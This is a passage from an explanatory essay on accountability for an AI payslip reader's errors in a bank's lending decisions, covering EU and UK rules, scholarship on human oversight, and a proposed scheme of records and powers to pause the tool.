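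None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Companies that break them will then face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines do not compensate applicants, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Dana's better route to compensation is the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people claim for damage caused by violations. She could claim from the bank. A vendor that only processes data for the bank is liable if it disobeyed the bank's instructions or broke one of the GDPR's specific rules for processors.

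### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

British regulators can also hold individuals responsible. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The senior managers regime has applied to banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other lenders since 2019. It requires a firm to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager, but they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

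In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by another company in its group, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank obtained enough evidence that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's assurance that its payslip reader is accurate, without asking for test results, runs a similar risk.

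The regime has no senior role specifically for AI. At Dana's bank, the head of operations might be responsible for the document tool, the chief risk officer for the scoring model and the head of consumer lending for the underwriters. Each could show that their own part worked acceptably. The bank should therefore give one of them responsibility for the whole decision, from the payslip to the letter.

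How much a manager must understand about an AI system is still uncertain. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers. The same month, the FCA launched the Mills Review into how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond, including whether existing accountability rules would need to adapt. Such rules are harder to apply to a system that acts with little human direction, because a manager cannot check each step in advance. But Dana's case needs no new theory of responsibility, because a manager who can read a daily count of mismatched incomes can take reasonable steps without knowing how a language model works.

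In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, set out practices for using AI in finance. The Board cannot bind banks, so the practices will affect a lender only if national regulators adopt them.

### Blaming the person who signs

The underwriter is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the refusal. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warned that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can take the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

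Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. But a light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open. The label "Verified income: 1,500" misleads an underwriter in much the same way, because the bank had verified only that a tool had found that number on a payslip.

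Blaming the underwriter would also do little to prevent the next error. Suppose a test with planted errors shows that the bank's underwriters catch only a fifth of misread incomes. Four out of five reviewers would then have missed the error in Dana's file. Dismissing the one who happened to get her file would not raise the catch rate, and might teach the others to spend their time protecting themselves.

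In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that these policies have two flaws. People mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect, because they tend to defer to algorithms and overrule them at the wrong times. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to a human check. Green proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the plan.

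Some of the field studies of overrides found that people improved on an algorithm's decisions, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong for lending. But Green's demand for evidence fits Dana's bank, which counted the underwriter's signature as a safeguard without ever testing whether underwriters noticed misread payslips. A requirement for public approval is harder to apply to a private company. The nearest equivalent would be for the bank's board to approve the arrangement after seeing the test results, which examiners could also inspect.

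An individual should still answer for the decision, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. It asks whether a bank could give its regulator the name of the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes, and specifies that the answer must be a human, not a committee or a department. This matters in practice because when five parties each contribute a little to a mistake, and each did roughly what its contract or job required, nobody has to fix the process unless someone is assigned to.

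The bank may only have shifted the blame from the underwriter to the manager, because a manager who is accountable for the document tool but cannot change the vendor, the workload or the screen is no better placed to prevent errors. The British regime partly meets this objection because it judges managers on whether they took reasonable steps, not on whether anything went wrong. It works only if the accountable manager also has the budget and authority to make changes.

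Holding managers personally liable can also increase wrongful refusals such as Dana's. These hardly ever show up in the accounts, so a manager who fears punishment may tighten the cut-offs to reduce the mistakes that do. The bank can counter this by judging the manager on refused applications too, using random audits and the errors that applicants report.

On balance, Elish and Green make a good case against holding the underwriter responsible for faults in the system, but their arguments do not apply to a manager who can change it. Underwriters should still answer for what they control. If the underwriter in this case had seen both income figures, had time to open the payslip and signed anyway, the failure would be the underwriter's own.

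### Records and the power to stop

The bank can settle most of these questions before anything goes wrong by deciding who keeps each record and who can stop each part of the process. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC framework mentions an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, monitoring and fallback arrangements. With such an inventory, the bank would have known at once which decisions relied on the payslip reader.

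It also needs a rule for when to pause the tool, such as whenever more than 8 of a day's 267 applications show a payslip income less than half the declared income. In normal times, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every two years. After the faulty update, it would have had about a 90% chance of pausing the tool on the first day.

Stopping must also be affordable, or managers will put it off. If checking a payslip by hand takes two minutes, 267 of them take about nine hours, so two members of staff could replace the tool while the scoring model kept running. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because an unnecessary pause costs a day's extra work, while a premature restart puts the error back into every new application. A junior employee can reasonably have the power to pause the tool, but a senior manager should see evidence of the repair before anyone switches it on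 again. For Dana's bank, the arrangement could look like this:

| Who | Record to keep | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Each version of the tool, what changed and the test results | Withdraws a faulty update and tells every affected bank |
| Credit bureau | The source of each entry, with disputes and corrections | Removes an entry that it cannot verify |
| Bank employee in charge of the tool and model | The inventory, daily checks of the input data and the figures used in each decision | Pauses the tool or the model without asking permission |
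| Underwriter | Documents opened, reasons for the decision and suspected errors | Holds any refusal and raises the alarm |
| Independent validator or auditor | Results of planted-error tests and random audits | Requires a pause until the bank has fixed a serious fault |
| Named senior manager | Decisions on workload, cut-offs and vendors, and the response to each warning | Stops all automatic decisions, and alone approves a restart |
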